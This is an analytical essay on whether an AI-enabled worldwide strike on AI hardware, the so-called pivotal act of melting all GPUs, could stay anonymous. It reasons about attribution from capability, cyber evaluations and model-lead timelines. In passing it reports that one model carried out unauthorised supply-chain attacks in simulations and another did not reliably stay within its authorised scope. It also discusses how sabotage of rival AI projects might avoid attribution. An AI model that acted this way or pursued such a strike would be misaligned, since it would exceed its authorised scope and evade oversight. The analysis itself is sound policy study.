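# Could a worldwide attack on AI hardware be anonymous? Inferring the attacker from the capability it reveals

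## The proposed strike on AI hardware and the argument that its author would be known

In the debate about risks from advanced AI, a pivotal act is a single decisive action, usually taken with a powerful AI, that stops anyone else from building a dangerous one. The standard example is destroying all the world's graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which developers train and run most large AI systems. It is a thought experiment, and the writer who made it famous says he does not advocate it. Some forum commenters object on practical grounds that the attacker could not stay anonymous, because only an organisation with an extraordinarily capable AI could disable the world's AI hardware, and very few organisations would have one. They mostly make this objection in passing and take the inference for granted.

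### The meaning of "pivotal act"

The term "pivotal act" comes from Arbital, an online reference site on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. Arbital's *Pivotal act* applies it to "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later" and warns against stretching it. Curing cancer does not qualify, however good it would be, because it would leave the danger from AI unchanged. An AI that prevented all hostile superintelligences (AIs far beyond human ability) from arising might qualify. The entry compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck in which a few aces stand for superintelligences. A card that slows the deal by one per cent matters far less than a joker that keeps any ace from ever coming up. Like the joker, a strike on AI hardware is meant to stop any superintelligence from ever arising.

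In *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, Raemon (2022) complains that people now use the term for anything that delays artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, by a few years or decades. The post appeared on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate takes place. It dates the Arbital entry to 2015 and the term's wider use to conversations that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) released in 2021. One commenter accepts that a delay would count if somebody also had a plan for using the time, such as a six-year plan and an act that gains six years. A strike that only delays AGI is easier than one that prevents it, so more actors could carry it out, and the strike would be weaker evidence against any one of them.

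Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI uses the narrower sense, stopping others from building dangerous AI. His *AGI Ruin* (2022) argues that someone has to do this while only one or a few actors have AGI. GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so he supposes that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. He also argues that an AI too weak to be dangerous could not stop its competitors.

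Yudkowsky does not say so, but it follows fairly directly that the attacker would struggle to stay anonymous, because the strike makes sense in the same period when the fewest actors could carry it out. An actor who waited until a dozen rivals had caught up would be harder to identify, but by then most of the reason for the strike would be gone.

### Why the example is melting GPUs

Issa Rice's wiki entry *Pivotal act* quotes a fuller wording from LessWrong, in which the act is to build self-replicating "open-air nanosystems" and use them "(only) to melt all GPUs". These nanosystems are hypothetical molecular-scale machines. In November 2021, readers commenting on a published dialogue between Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, discussed a stronger version in which the machines would also stop anyone from building a new system with more than one networked GPU. Without that addition,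 the effect of a one-off strike, even one on the chip factories, would wear off as people rebuilt.

In the same thread, Yudkowsky called melting all GPUs an unrealistic pivotal act and said that this was why he talked about it. He thought that no pivotal act could be respectably proposed in public, so he chose one that he had a good reason to disown. His reason was that nanomachines loose over the whole surface of the Earth would be very hard to align, much harder than the easiest pivotal act he could see, which he did not name. *AGI Ruin* repeats the disclaimer and calls the example "a mild overestimate" of the power required. Yudkowsky uses the example there to test proposed alignment methods. He asks whether each would work on a system able to shut down every GPU in the world, and finds that many would not.

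If the act someone would really attempt is easier than melting all GPUs, the inference from the act to its author has to hold for that easier act too. Yudkowsky's only indication of how much easier it might be is the word "mild".

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who opposes such plans, defined the category more broadly. His *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) lists four forcible ways to shut down rival projects: cyber sabotage, physical sabotage of hardware, social sabotage through mass media campaigns, and threats backed by a show of power. Sabotage could in principle be anonymous. Threats are harder to make anonymously because somebody has to make the demand, though an extortionist can use a false name.

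In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch proposed replacing the pivotal act, in which one person, institution or AI system makes the whole change, with a pivotal process, in which several states and companies each make part of it. The question of a hidden author would hardly arise for such a process, because so many institutions would have to take part knowingly. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening these things are, and that nobody could judge whether Critch's alternative was less frightening until Critch made it more specific.

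### The two comments behind the argument

A reader of the Ngo dialogue asked Yudkowsky whether he expected a major government or a coalition of governments to back the team that melted the GPUs. Otherwise, the reader expected the nearest authority to arrest the team and confiscate its AGI as soon as the act occurred, then force the team to use the AGI for other goals.

Yudkowsky's reply dealt with politics and deterrence. He could not see the present owners of the big AI companies, or their governments, knowingly going along with a deliberate pivotal act. He found it easier to picture Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, forming a sealed-off team or making an emergency pact with Singapore, and he added that machines able to melt GPUs could probably melt other things. Neither he nor the reader, as the discussion went on, suggested that the authorities might fail to work out whom to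 arrest. The reader thought Singapore's backing would not be enough, because larger governments would be tempted to seize the AGI from a small state, and that state would be under heavy legal and diplomatic pressure for having destroyed other people's property. Both objections assume that everyone would know which state was involved.

The other comment is on Critch's 2022 post. Its writer was surprised that people did not push back harder on the idea of a pivotal act that would not "give up the game", meaning reveal that one has AGI and get seized at once by the nearest state power. Most of the comment is about whether such an act is feasible at all. On secrecy, the writer argues that a developer would be exposed *before* the act, because it would need an enormous and peculiar factory, its technicians would talk in bars, and competitors would notice that it was doing something new and hard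 to explain.

A developer's preparations could expose it through ordinary evidence such as purchases, buildings and careless talk. Investigators could also infer the attacker from the strike itself by considering who was capable of it, which would work even if the preparations had left no trace. If the developer were caught while still preparing, nobody would need that inference. The phrase "give up the game" covers both possibilities, but only the inference from capability supports the strong claim that anonymity is impossible even for a careful actor.

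Another commenter on Critch's post, the third example here, took the same assumption for granted. The commenter had never understood what a team was supposed to do after it had melted the GPUs, since every government on Earth would then regard it as an enemy and destroy it unless it could defend itself. Governments could treat the team as an enemy only if they knew, or believed they knew, which team it was.

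*Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, a later forum post, also supports the expectation of seizure. It argues that governments will want to control AGI to the extent that they believe in its potential, and that they have ample power to do so, at least within their borders. Borders also affect attribution, the judgement about who carried out an attack. The host state, which has legal authority over a developer working in its territory, has only its own developers to examine and can question their staff. A rival government abroad has to choose among developers in several countries and has much less access to any of them. The reader who spoke of the "nearest authority" was therefore describing the observer with the easiest task. A distant rival or the public might not identify the attacker as quickly or as confidently.

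### The argument set out in steps

None of these comments spells out the reasoning. In full it needs four premises:

1. Disabling nearly all AI hardware in every country requires a particular capability, C.
2. Very few actors have C at the time of the act.
3. Observers know roughly who those actors are.
4. No other explanation fits what observers see.
5. Therefore observers know, or nearly know, who did it.

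The argument in the comments assumes that disabling AI hardware worldwide requires C, here the possession of a very advanced AI. Yudkowsky's claim that there are no weak pivotal acts supports this assumption. The assumption fails if a more ordinary capability would be enough. For example, a supplier that every data centre trusts might be able to cause a very large effect without unusual technical ability. Critch thought that humanity should develop means of shutting down AI hardware in an emergency, but objected to AI developers planning them. If humanity followed his advice, the ability to disable hardware would no longer show that its user had a leading AI.

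Assessing whether few actors have C, and whether observers know who they are, requires a survey of the developers and states that could come under suspicion. The first claim can be true while the second is false. Suppose that three companies are known to have C and a secret state programme has it too. Few actors have C, but the observers' list omits the state programme, and if that programme carried out the strike, observers would blame an innocent company with some confidence. Premise 3 is a claim about what observers know, and an actor planning a secret strike would have a strong reason to make it false by keeping its best system unannounced.

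The argument depends most on premise 4, that nothing else fits, but the comments discuss it least. Past attacks in which investigators reasoned from capability give some idea of how reliable the premise is, and the ways an author might stay hidden show where it could fail. Observers would have to rule out an accident, an attack that one actor had disguised as another's, and an AI that acted without orders from its developer. Motive would help them. Another forum post, *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, argues that the first group to control AGI will probably attempt a pivotal act before AGI spreads, even at some risk. Observers who believed that prediction would suspect the leading developer as soon as the chips failed, whether or not it was responsible.

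Even if all four premises hold, they support the conclusion only weakly, because "very few" actors can still be more than one. If three actors have C and nothing else tells them apart, each has a one in three probability of being the author, and "nearly known" overstates that. Before raiding a company or threatening another state, a government would want to know how far the probability had risen above one in three and how much certainty its response required. The comments go from the act to the arrest without addressing this.

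### Three meanings of "covert"

A "covert" strike on AI hardware could mean one that nobody notices, one that people notice but cannot tell who did it, or one whose attacker is known but does not admit it.

A strike that disabled AI hardware worldwide could hardly go unnoticed. Every owner of a large data centre would find it out of use, and so would their customers. Yudkowsky remarks in *AGI Ruin* that nobody gets a thousand failed tries at burning all GPUs, because "people will notice". A quieter attack, suggested in the discussion of Critch's post, would stop rival AIs from working and have no other effect. Victims might for a while mistake this for a fault of their own, but the same fault in every country at once would be hard to put down to bad luck. If observers did put it down to an accident, they would have noticed the event but not that it was an attack, and premise 4 would fail.

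The argument from capability disputes that the attacker could remain unidentified. It argues that the whole world would see the strike's effect, and that this effect would narrow the possible attackers to one suspect or a very short list. Refuting it would require showing either that the list would be long or that observers would have the wrong list.

The argument has no bearing on whether the author admits the attack. A state can deny an act that every foreign ministry privately believes it committed, and it keeps its deniability as long as nobody can publicly refute the denial. Deniability would help little in the scenarios the commenters imagine, because a government that means to seize an AGI can act on a private belief. It would help more against a government that had to persuade allies or its own public before acting. Yudkowsky remarks that the machines could melt other things, but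 a threat to do so would protect the author only if the governments it was meant to deter believed the author had the machines. A team that relied on such a threat would therefore have to let those governments know, or at least suspect, who it was, though it could still deny the attack in public.

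## What disabling AI hardware worldwide would take, and what it would show

Commenters who expect governments to find the attacker assume that only a very advanced AI could disable the world's AI hardware. Whether that is true depends on the method. The table compares four broad methods by what observers could infer about the attacker if each one succeeded.

| Route | What success would mainly show | Whom it would point to |
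|---|---|---|
| New physical technology | Unusual intelligence, and the means to manufacture what it designed | A leading AI developer or its host state |
| Cyber operations on a global scale | Unusual skill at finding and using flaws in many different systems | A leading AI developer, or a state using its AI |
| Misuse of a trusted supplier's position | Access | The supplier, its staff, its government, or an intruder |
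| Conventional military force | Ordinary state resources and a readiness for war | A major military power |

Yudkowsky's nanomachines are the standard example of new physical technology. Nobody can build them today, so if GPUs melted in every country tomorrow, observers would conclude that somebody was far ahead of published science. A brilliant human laboratory might be responsible, but most people who follow AI would first suspect that an AI had done the research. The commenters had this case in mind, and it supports their argument best.

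A global cyber operation would be somewhat weaker evidence of advanced AI, because intelligence agencies broke into well-guarded systems long before it existed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, write that only highly skilled operatives or states have the expertise for an operation like Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. They expect AI to spread that expertise to much smaller groups. Disabling nearly all of the world's AI hardware would mean defeating thousands of differently built systems at about the same time, which is probably more expert work than any human team could do. Observers would have good reason to suspect an AI, but this would narrow the list of suspects less once many groups had capable hacking systems.

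Data centres get their components and software from a limited number of trusted suppliers. One of these suppliers, or someone who had infiltrated it, could do damage that an outsider would need extraordinary skill to match. In 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike accidentally disabled computers around the world. The list of suspects after an attack through a supplier might still be short, but it would consist of chip makers, software vendors and their governments, and would not necessarily include a leading AI developer.

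Governments could create more such positions. To counter smuggling, Hendrycks and colleagues propose AI chips that check their own location and shut down their main functions if someone moves them to a forbidden country or tampers with them. They also mention "joint off-switches" that would let several states halt AI projects together. An actor able to trigger an off-switch on most of the world's chips could disable them without having any AI. Yudkowsky dismissed Critch's emergency shutdown tools as impossible in practice. If he is right about the politics, few such positions will exist.

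Access and capability also overlap, since a capable AI might gain a supplier's access by breaking into its systems. In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks reach their victims through a supplier they trust. Investigators who traced a worldwide strike to a supplier would therefore still have to find out whether the supplier itself, a spy or an intruding AI was responsible.

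A missile attack would require no AI. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, nobody can currently defend above-ground data centres against hypersonic missiles. But striking data centres worldwide would mean attacking every other major power at once, including several with nuclear weapons, so it is hard to imagine a government choosing to do it. The attacker would not be anonymous either, because other states would track the launches and would not need to work out who had the best AI.

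A worldwide strike would therefore require a leading AI if it used new physical technology, would plausibly require one if it used cyber operations, and would not require one if it used supplier access or military force. Observers would have to learn how the strike was done before they could infer much about the attacker from it. They could work this out quickly if the chips had melted. If the chips simply stopped working, engineers might need weeks to find the cause, and a government that blamed a rival's AI in the meantime would be guessing.

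### Sabotaging a single project

All these means are much easier to use against one target, and Hendrycks and colleagues base their strategy on this. They describe a deterrent called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), modelled on nuclear mutual assured destruction, in which a state that seeks dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it is complete. The rivals' options escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers quietly spoil the training of an AI system, then to open cyberattacks, and then to physical attacks on data centres. Only the last step, which they call broader hostilities, includes a large-scale attack on many data centres.

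The three authors consider sabotage relatively easy, and their deterrent depends on this, because a state that is behind in AI has to be able to disable the project of a state that is ahead. A successful act of sabotage would therefore show little about the attacker except that it had a competent intelligence service. The victim could name several states able to do it, but couldn't tell from ability alone which one was responsible.

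The authors warn that AI-assisted attacks may be harder to trace, which could tempt attackers who expect to stay unidentified and makes escalation between great powers more likely. They give this warning in a passage about attacks on infrastructure such as power grids. For AI projects, they add that training runs are unpredictable even when nothing is wrong, which provides cover for many cyberattacks, and that some of these attacks leave few signs of intrusion. But they also want each side's *readiness* to sabotage to be common knowledge, so that nobody misreads an attack. A government could make its readiness known without admitting to any particular operation.

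The victims of a worldwide strike on AI hardware would know they had been attacked, whereas the victims of covert sabotage may never find out, because a disappointing training run has many innocent explanations.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, are more pessimistic about attribution. They count clear attribution among the features that make nuclear deterrence work and that MAIM lacks. They argue that an advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and habits of communication, and that a swarm of AI agents might have no clear operator at all. Both difficulties concern the traces an attack leaves behind, which the inference from capability does not rely on. Even if an AI were good enough to erase or forge every trace, observers could still ask who had an AI that good. After a worldwide strike, unlike the sabotage of one project, the list of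 suspects might be very short.

### Why coverage shortens the list

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that sabotage could slow a rival's AI development but not stop it. AI hardware is spread out, physically varied and owned by different organisations. Defenders would probably notice an attack and stop it before it reached most of its targets, even if they had to turn off the power. MIRI estimates that even Stuxnet affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have affected. It would also be hard to hit enough targets with conventional weapons.

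Wildeford and Delaney add that states can rebuild destroyed data centres and move training to other sites. A commenter on Critch's post points out that no network attack would reach spare machines in storage, offline backups, or networks with no internet connection.

These writers explain why a worldwide strike would probably fail. If one succeeded anyway, each obstacle they list would become evidence about the attacker, who must have been able to overcome it. An actor able to disable 95 per cent of the world's AI hardware could also have disabled half of it, but many actors able to disable half could not reach 95 per cent. For any one route, the number of actors capable of the larger attack can't exceed the number capable of the smaller one, and it is probably much lower. In an invented example, ten states could disable one large data centre, four could disable most of the hardware in one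 country, and only one actor could disable nearly all of it worldwide.

Partial damage is harder to interpret. The attacker may have done all it could, or it may have stopped early to look like a weaker actor. But if it stops early, somebody can use any data centre still working to train the system that the strike was meant to prevent. A developer that wants a pivotal act, rather than a delay of a year or two, therefore has to accept most of the risk of being identified that comes with disabling all AI hardware.

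The pattern of damage would also be evidence about the attacker. If only one manufacturer's chips failed, observers would suspect someone with access to that manufacturer. Failures across manufacturers, operators and isolated networks would be hard to explain by access to a single supplier and would suggest unusual capability. In practice the two patterns could look alike, because few companies can make the GPUs that the most advanced models need, as Hendrycks and colleagues note. One supplier's customers may hold much of the world's AI hardware, so an attacker with access to that supplier could disable much of it without unusual capability. Investigators would learn most from whether old chips, rarer makes and machines that had never been online also failed.

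A developer that disabled everyone else's data centres but left its own running would stand out immediately. If it disabled its own as well, it would lose the AI it had used for the attack, unless it had hidden some machines beforehand.

### Would the preparations give the project away?

The commenter on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* who worried about "giving up the game" argued from engineering experience that no developer would get as far as the strike, because time and resources, rather than intelligence, limit such acts. In the commenter's work on hardware and software systems, thinking of a solution probably took less than 1 per cent of the engineering effort, and almost all the rest went into finding out why the solution did not yet work.

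A wholly new kind of machine needs new production equipment, which needs parts. According to the commenter, standard electronic components took 12 to 15 weeks to arrive before the chip shortage of the early 2020s, and some took a year or more during it. When the first version fails, the engineers look for the cause, change the design and wait for parts again. The process takes months or years and costs billions of dollars. Even a company with a working process cannot speed it up very much. Pfizer, by the commenter's account, was aiming to cut the time it takes to make a batch of its mRNA vaccine from 15 weeks to 8.

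The commenter argues that even an AI able to simulate everything in advance would face these delays. Human contractors would still connect things wrongly. The simulation would also need a complete theory of physics, which nobody has, and at some point only an experiment can decide between rival theories. Every delay would give outsiders more time to notice the project.

Another participant replied that life was a better comparison than the human technology the commenter was picturing. Living things copy themselves and assemble into large structures from simple, abundant ingredients, so a good enough designer might need to make only one tiny machine that would produce the rest. The commenter found this elegant but answered that somebody would still have to build the first machine, using laboratory tools that the developer may not own and that may not exist yet. These constraints would disappear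 only if the AI could supply a recipe that someone could follow at home with tweezers and mail-order materials.

Another reply was that the objection concerns hiding from one's host state, so it does not apply if the developer is a state or has a state's backing. This is partly convincing, because a government can issue its own permits, classify the work and keep the staff under guard. But rival governments would still be watching from outside. Hendrycks and colleagues expect satellites to spot a large national AI project easily, though a satellite image of a building does not show what people are making inside it.

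The objection is strong against a private company trying to build new physical technology quickly. No AI has shown that it can go from a design to a working machine of a new kind with almost no experiments. The comparison with life shows only that such machines are possible, not that an AI could get one right on the first attempt. The reply may still hold for systems much more capable than today's, but neither side can say how much more capable they would have to be.

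Even if the reply is right, a secret attacker would gain less than it seems. If the system needed few visible steps, investigators would have less ordinary evidence. But an AI that can skip years of testing is rarer than one that can't, so once investigators knew how the attacker had done it, they would have fewer suspects. An attacker with a more ordinary AI would need the factories and would leave the usual evidence.

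The objection is weakest against cyber operations, because a developer can search for software flaws on computers it already owns. The work need not involve a new factory or an order that a supplier could mention. The commenter argues that cyber operations would fail too, since an attacker would need separate flaws for many different systems and would have to use them all together, but that only questions whether the attack would work.

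### What AI systems have done in tests

Cyber operations are also the route with test results. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, describes a simulated attack on a corporate network called "The Last Ones". The attack has 32 steps, from first exploration to full control of the network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. The network is small, with about 20 computers in four sections by AISI's count. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model.

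AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), published in May, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed the same attack in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version of Mythos Preview in 6. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before. In July AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which planned to publish the model's weights so that anyone could run it. Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" once in 10 attempts. CAISI (2026) reports that four publicly released closed models had also completed it by then, the best of them in 7 of 10 attempts. A full completion would have pointed to Anthropic in April, but to any of at least three companies in two countries by the end of July.

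The simulations differ greatly from the strike in the argument. The testers give the model access to the network at the start and set up a path through it. Nobody defends the network, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. In April AISI declined to say whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. The simulations also measure control of a network, not lasting damage to the machines in it. The engineering commenter thought an attack that could not physically break the hardware would cause only a minor delay.

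GPT-6 Astra has since closed part of that gap. In September 2026 OpenAI rated it "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI gives that rating to models that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI's Astra Becomes First Model to Cross Critical Cybersecurity Threshold* explains that a model can also qualify by carrying out a complete attack on a hardened target from only a general instruction. Amelia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, told reporters that Astra could develop exploits for previously unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). That ability is much closer to what a global cyber operation would require than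 the ability to take over 20 undefended computers.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, was more reserved in its outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Astra's average success rate was 100 per cent on individual tasks in simulated network attack, up from 94 per cent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100 per cent on tasks in finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85. On evasion it scored 52 per cent, barely above Sol's 51, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Evasion matters here because, if MIRI is right, a worldwide attack fails when defenders notice it early.

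No published test shows an AI able to disable hardware across many defended networks at once, let alone nearly all of them, but models may approach that ability quickly. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and the next two models it tested were well ahead of that trend. If several developers reached the ability needed for a worldwide strike as close together as they completed "The Last Ones", only a strike within the first few months would point to a single attacker.

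## Which developers and states could be suspected

A worldwide strike would point to a single developer only while no other developer could carry one out. Released models give a rough idea of how long such a lead might last. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the first of 17 changes of lead up to June 2026. The new leaders held the top score for a median of about seven weeks, and none held it for 100 days.

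Epoch counts models rather than companies, and a new leading model often comes from the same company as the last one. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days from September 2024 and o1 led for the next 98, so OpenAI held the lead for more than six months. Epoch also counts any rise in the top score as a change of lead, even one within the margin of error. In June 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was 0.3 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but the uncertainty range around each score was more than ten points wide, so either company could reasonably have been named as the developer with the best AI that month.

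The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a gap in points can be roughly converted into months. The table does this for six developers, using each one's best released model in Epoch's data to June 2026.

| Developer | Country | Best released model | Score | Rough distance behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | None |
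| Anthropic | United States | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | A week |
| Google DeepMind | United States | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 5 months |
| Meta | United States | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 6 months |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 7 months |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 7 months |

Nobody knows what score an AI would need before it could disable the world's AI hardware, or whether this index is a good guide to that ability. If the threshold had been 160 points, the suspects in June 2026 would have been two American companies, but at 150 they would have been at least seven companies in two countries. The premise that very few actors have the capability therefore depends on the date of the strike as well as its difficulty.

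### How soon others could have a copy

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, for anyone to download. Once an open-weight model had the capability needed for the strike, access to a good enough AI would no longer narrow the list of suspects. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones.

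That estimate is generous to the open models. Epoch treated an open model as having caught up with an older closed one unless the closed one was better by a statistically significant margin. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months. The looser rule seems right for listing suspects, because an investigator should keep an actor on the list until there is evidence that it was not capable. Accusing a particular actor would require the stricter rule.

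Cyber ability matters more here than average ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models four months older. On simulated network attacks it matched a model almost seven months older, though AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. AISI also warns that the result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

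Estimates from the following months disagree. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the closed models on cyber tasks in October 2026. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) puts Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed models on general ability on 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Chinese models, most of them open-weight, could fall as much as nine months behind, because the United States has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad and American developers have become better at preventing distillation (training one model on the outputs of another).

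If a strike came five months after the first developer became capable of it, an investigator using the shortest of these estimates, three months, would count everyone with a downloaded model and enough hardware as a suspect, while one using the longest, nine months, would rule them all out.

### Why the scores may mislead

All of these figures describe models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI notes that leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models, for safety, business or competitive reasons. OpenAI had two such models in autumn 2026. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. In October, OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, with 722 mathematical manuscripts from another unreleased model. Mathematicians could check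 the proofs but could not find out what else the model could do. Outsiders knew of these two models only because OpenAI or the press had disclosed them.

If unreleased models put the real leader further ahead than its released models suggest, fewer actors have the capability than the scores imply. This supports the premise that the list of suspects is short. But outsiders are then less likely to know who the leader is, which undermines the premise that they could write the list down.

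An average score can also hide a weakness in the ability that matters. In July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* reported that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had finished ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's ranking of text models. Until then, American policymakers had been reassured by estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. In April, CAISI had found DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, about eight months behind. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that when AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on offensive cyber tasks, it was far behind the leading American models and failed at the hardest levels of an exploit-development benchmark. Someone who relied on the general ranking would have added Moonshot to a list of suspects for a cyber strike too early.

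The same caution applies to Kimi K3.1 Pro. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that it beat GPT-6 Astra on a financial research benchmark. But on Artificial Analysis' much broader index, it scored 47 points against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to Tom's Hardware.

Developers of open-weight models may also tune them to well-known public benchmarks. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models*, compares public benchmarks with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. The post also cautions that private benchmarks can make open models look worse than they are, because the people who run them often use outside hosting companies, which may host the models poorly.

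The need for computing power might shorten the list of suspects more than any of these corrections. Anyone who downloads a model still needs data centres to run it on a large scale. One long attempt by GLM-5.2 at AISI's small simulated network cost about $46, which a hobbyist could afford, but a cyber strike on nearly all AI hardware might require the attacker to have a large data centre of its own. In that case, investigators could rule out most people with a copy of the model, but not major states and cloud companies. Nobody knows how much computing power the strike would take, and a more efficient model would need less.

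### How a list of one becomes a list of several

Suppose developer A finishes a system that could carry out the strike and doesn't announce it. The timeline below is invented, but it uses the lags between released models as a guide to when others would catch up.

| Time since A reached the capability | Who might have it by then | Basis for the timing |
|---|---|---|
| First day | A, including any employee who can use the system freely | Assumed |
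| First weeks | A's host state, outside testers, selected customers, and anyone who has stolen the weights | A's own decisions and the quality of its security |
| About two months | A second developer, B | Median time at the top of the index kept by Epoch AI |
| Four to seven months | Anyone with an open-weight model and enough hardware | Cyber lags from AISI and Epoch AI |

A strike on the first day would point to A, and one in the tenth week to A or B. After seven months, the shortage of large data centres would be the main thing limiting the list of suspects. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky guessed that five others would catch up with the leader within two years. Released models suggest they would catch up sooner.

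Observers would also have trouble knowing when A first had its system. Epoch and AISI measure the time between releases, but A would have had its system before releasing it, and B may have an unreleased system too. A government that learned of A's system three months after it was built might think A had just built it.

The timeline assumes that the followers keep pace, but *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) gives a reason to doubt this. Wildeford and Delaney had doubted that any state could gain a decisive advantage, noting that the United States and China were probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a country could go from a small lead to an overwhelming one through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over AI research entirely and design their own successors. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right, A could stay the only suspect for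 much longer than seven weeks, at least among developers that built their own systems. Past changes of lead can't settle this, because none of the models involved came out of a fully automated research programme.

### Employees, customers, thieves and secret programmes

Even on the first day, observers who blamed A might correctly identify the system used in the attack but not who decided to use it. An employee with enough freedom to run the system could do so without the knowledge of A's management.

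Developers also let outsiders use their strongest models early. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) mentions that partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing used Claude Mythos Preview before its public release, and OpenAI has restricted Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. These outsiders add to the list of suspects, but A could probably rule most of them out because, as AISI explains, the developer of a closed model can monitor how people use it. A would have records to show investigators, but a foreign government would have to decide whether to believe records supplied by the main suspect.

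A thief who copied the weights could run the system elsewhere, and A would have no record of what the thief did with it. Hendrycks and Khoja call security at most AI laboratories "remarkably lax" and say that well-resourced states can get at the information inside. They also mention that states with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, may hope to steal their rivals' best models. A list of suspects based on published rankings would omit such a state. If A had not noticed the theft, it could not suggest the thief as an alternative suspect.

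Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the most advanced AI development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. If a state secretly built its own system, other governments would probably notice the data centre. A programme that began with a stolen model, or with one that the state had required a domestic company to hand over, would be easier to hide because it would skip training and need only enough hardware to run the finished system.

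The host state could also use A's system with A's knowledge. American and British testing institutes already run leading models themselves, so a government can use an AI it did not build.

### Developer or host state?

The leading AI company changes often but has remained American. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to about the end of 2025, the best Chinese model was on average seven months behind the best American one, with a gap that ranged from four to fourteen months. In June 2026, a foreign government that could not tell whether the developer was OpenAI or Anthropic could still have been fairly confident that it was American, and so that the United States was the state to blame or negotiate with.

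Some developers are hard to assign to a single country. Epoch listed Google DeepMind under both the United States and the United Kingdom in the data for its comparison of American and Chinese models, but under the United States alone in its later data on changes of lead. A company can have owners in one country, researchers in another and data centres in several more, and each government might have some legal power over it.

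A rival that knew the system was American would still not know whether the American government had used it. A strike ordered by a president and one decided by a company's chief executive could involve the same model, data centres and engineers. Few people would know whether the government had ordered the strike, been briefed on it or chosen not to ask about it, so a rival would have to find out through espionage, a leak or a confession.

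According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), China's leading AI companies have close ties to their government and must by law assist it whenever it asks. Many foreign governments would therefore find it hard to believe that a Chinese developer had acted alone, though the law would not prove that the government had asked for help with the attack. In the United States, private companies lead AI development, and MIRI suggests that a state might let them press ahead because it fears that any intervention would spoil its chance of winning. Such a government might know little about what a company's best system could do, and might not know about the strike until it was in the news.

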